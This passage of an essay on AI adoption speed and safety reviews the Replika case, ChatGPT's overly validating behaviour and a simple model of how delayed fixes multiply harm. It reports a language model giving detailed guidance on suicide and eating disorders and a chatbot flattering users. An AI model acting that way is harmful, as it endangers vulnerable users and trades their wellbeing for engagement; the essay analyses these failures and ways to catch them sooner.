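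But OpenAI had much earlier warnings. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the app Replika used OpenAI's language model to provide artificial friends, and some users became so attached that they said they needed them to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance when she tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicide. Staff argued over whether to allow such uses, and OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

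This is close to the sequence that the normal-technology view relies on. A less capable system was released to a small number of users first, and the problem appeared among them. OpenAI had five years to prepare but was slow to notice distressed ChatGPT users in 2025. It acted much faster once the cases reached the press and the courts.

Companies also have a financial reason to delay some fixes. Suppose a company with 1.2 billion users would lose 0.5% of them by making its chatbot less flattering. If each user is worth $10 a year, as in the earlier example, the fix would cost $60 million a year, and each month of delay would save $5 million. In the model, delaying the fix by another six months raises the number of people harmed from 400 to 1,600 if users double every 3 months, and from 141 to 200 if they double every 12. OpenAI did release the less validating GPT-5, but its "Code Orange"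 came only two months later.

Slower growth may even strengthen this resistance. A company that is gaining users quickly can accept losing a few to a safer model, but one whose growth has stalled may feel that it can't. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled about every eight months, on average, between late 2023 and October 2025, when it had 800 million. Since then, they have grown at a rate that would double them in about nineteen months. The pressure to make the product more engaging may therefore be greatest when adoption has slowed enough to make repairs easier.

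Noticing faults sooner reduces harm at any pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report harmful incidents, all of which could help a company or regulator act after fewer cases. If a company's users double every 3 months and it notices a fault after 25 cases, the fault will have harmed 100 people by the end of a six-month repair. That is fewer than the 141 harmed if users double every 12 months but the company notices the fault only after 100 cases.
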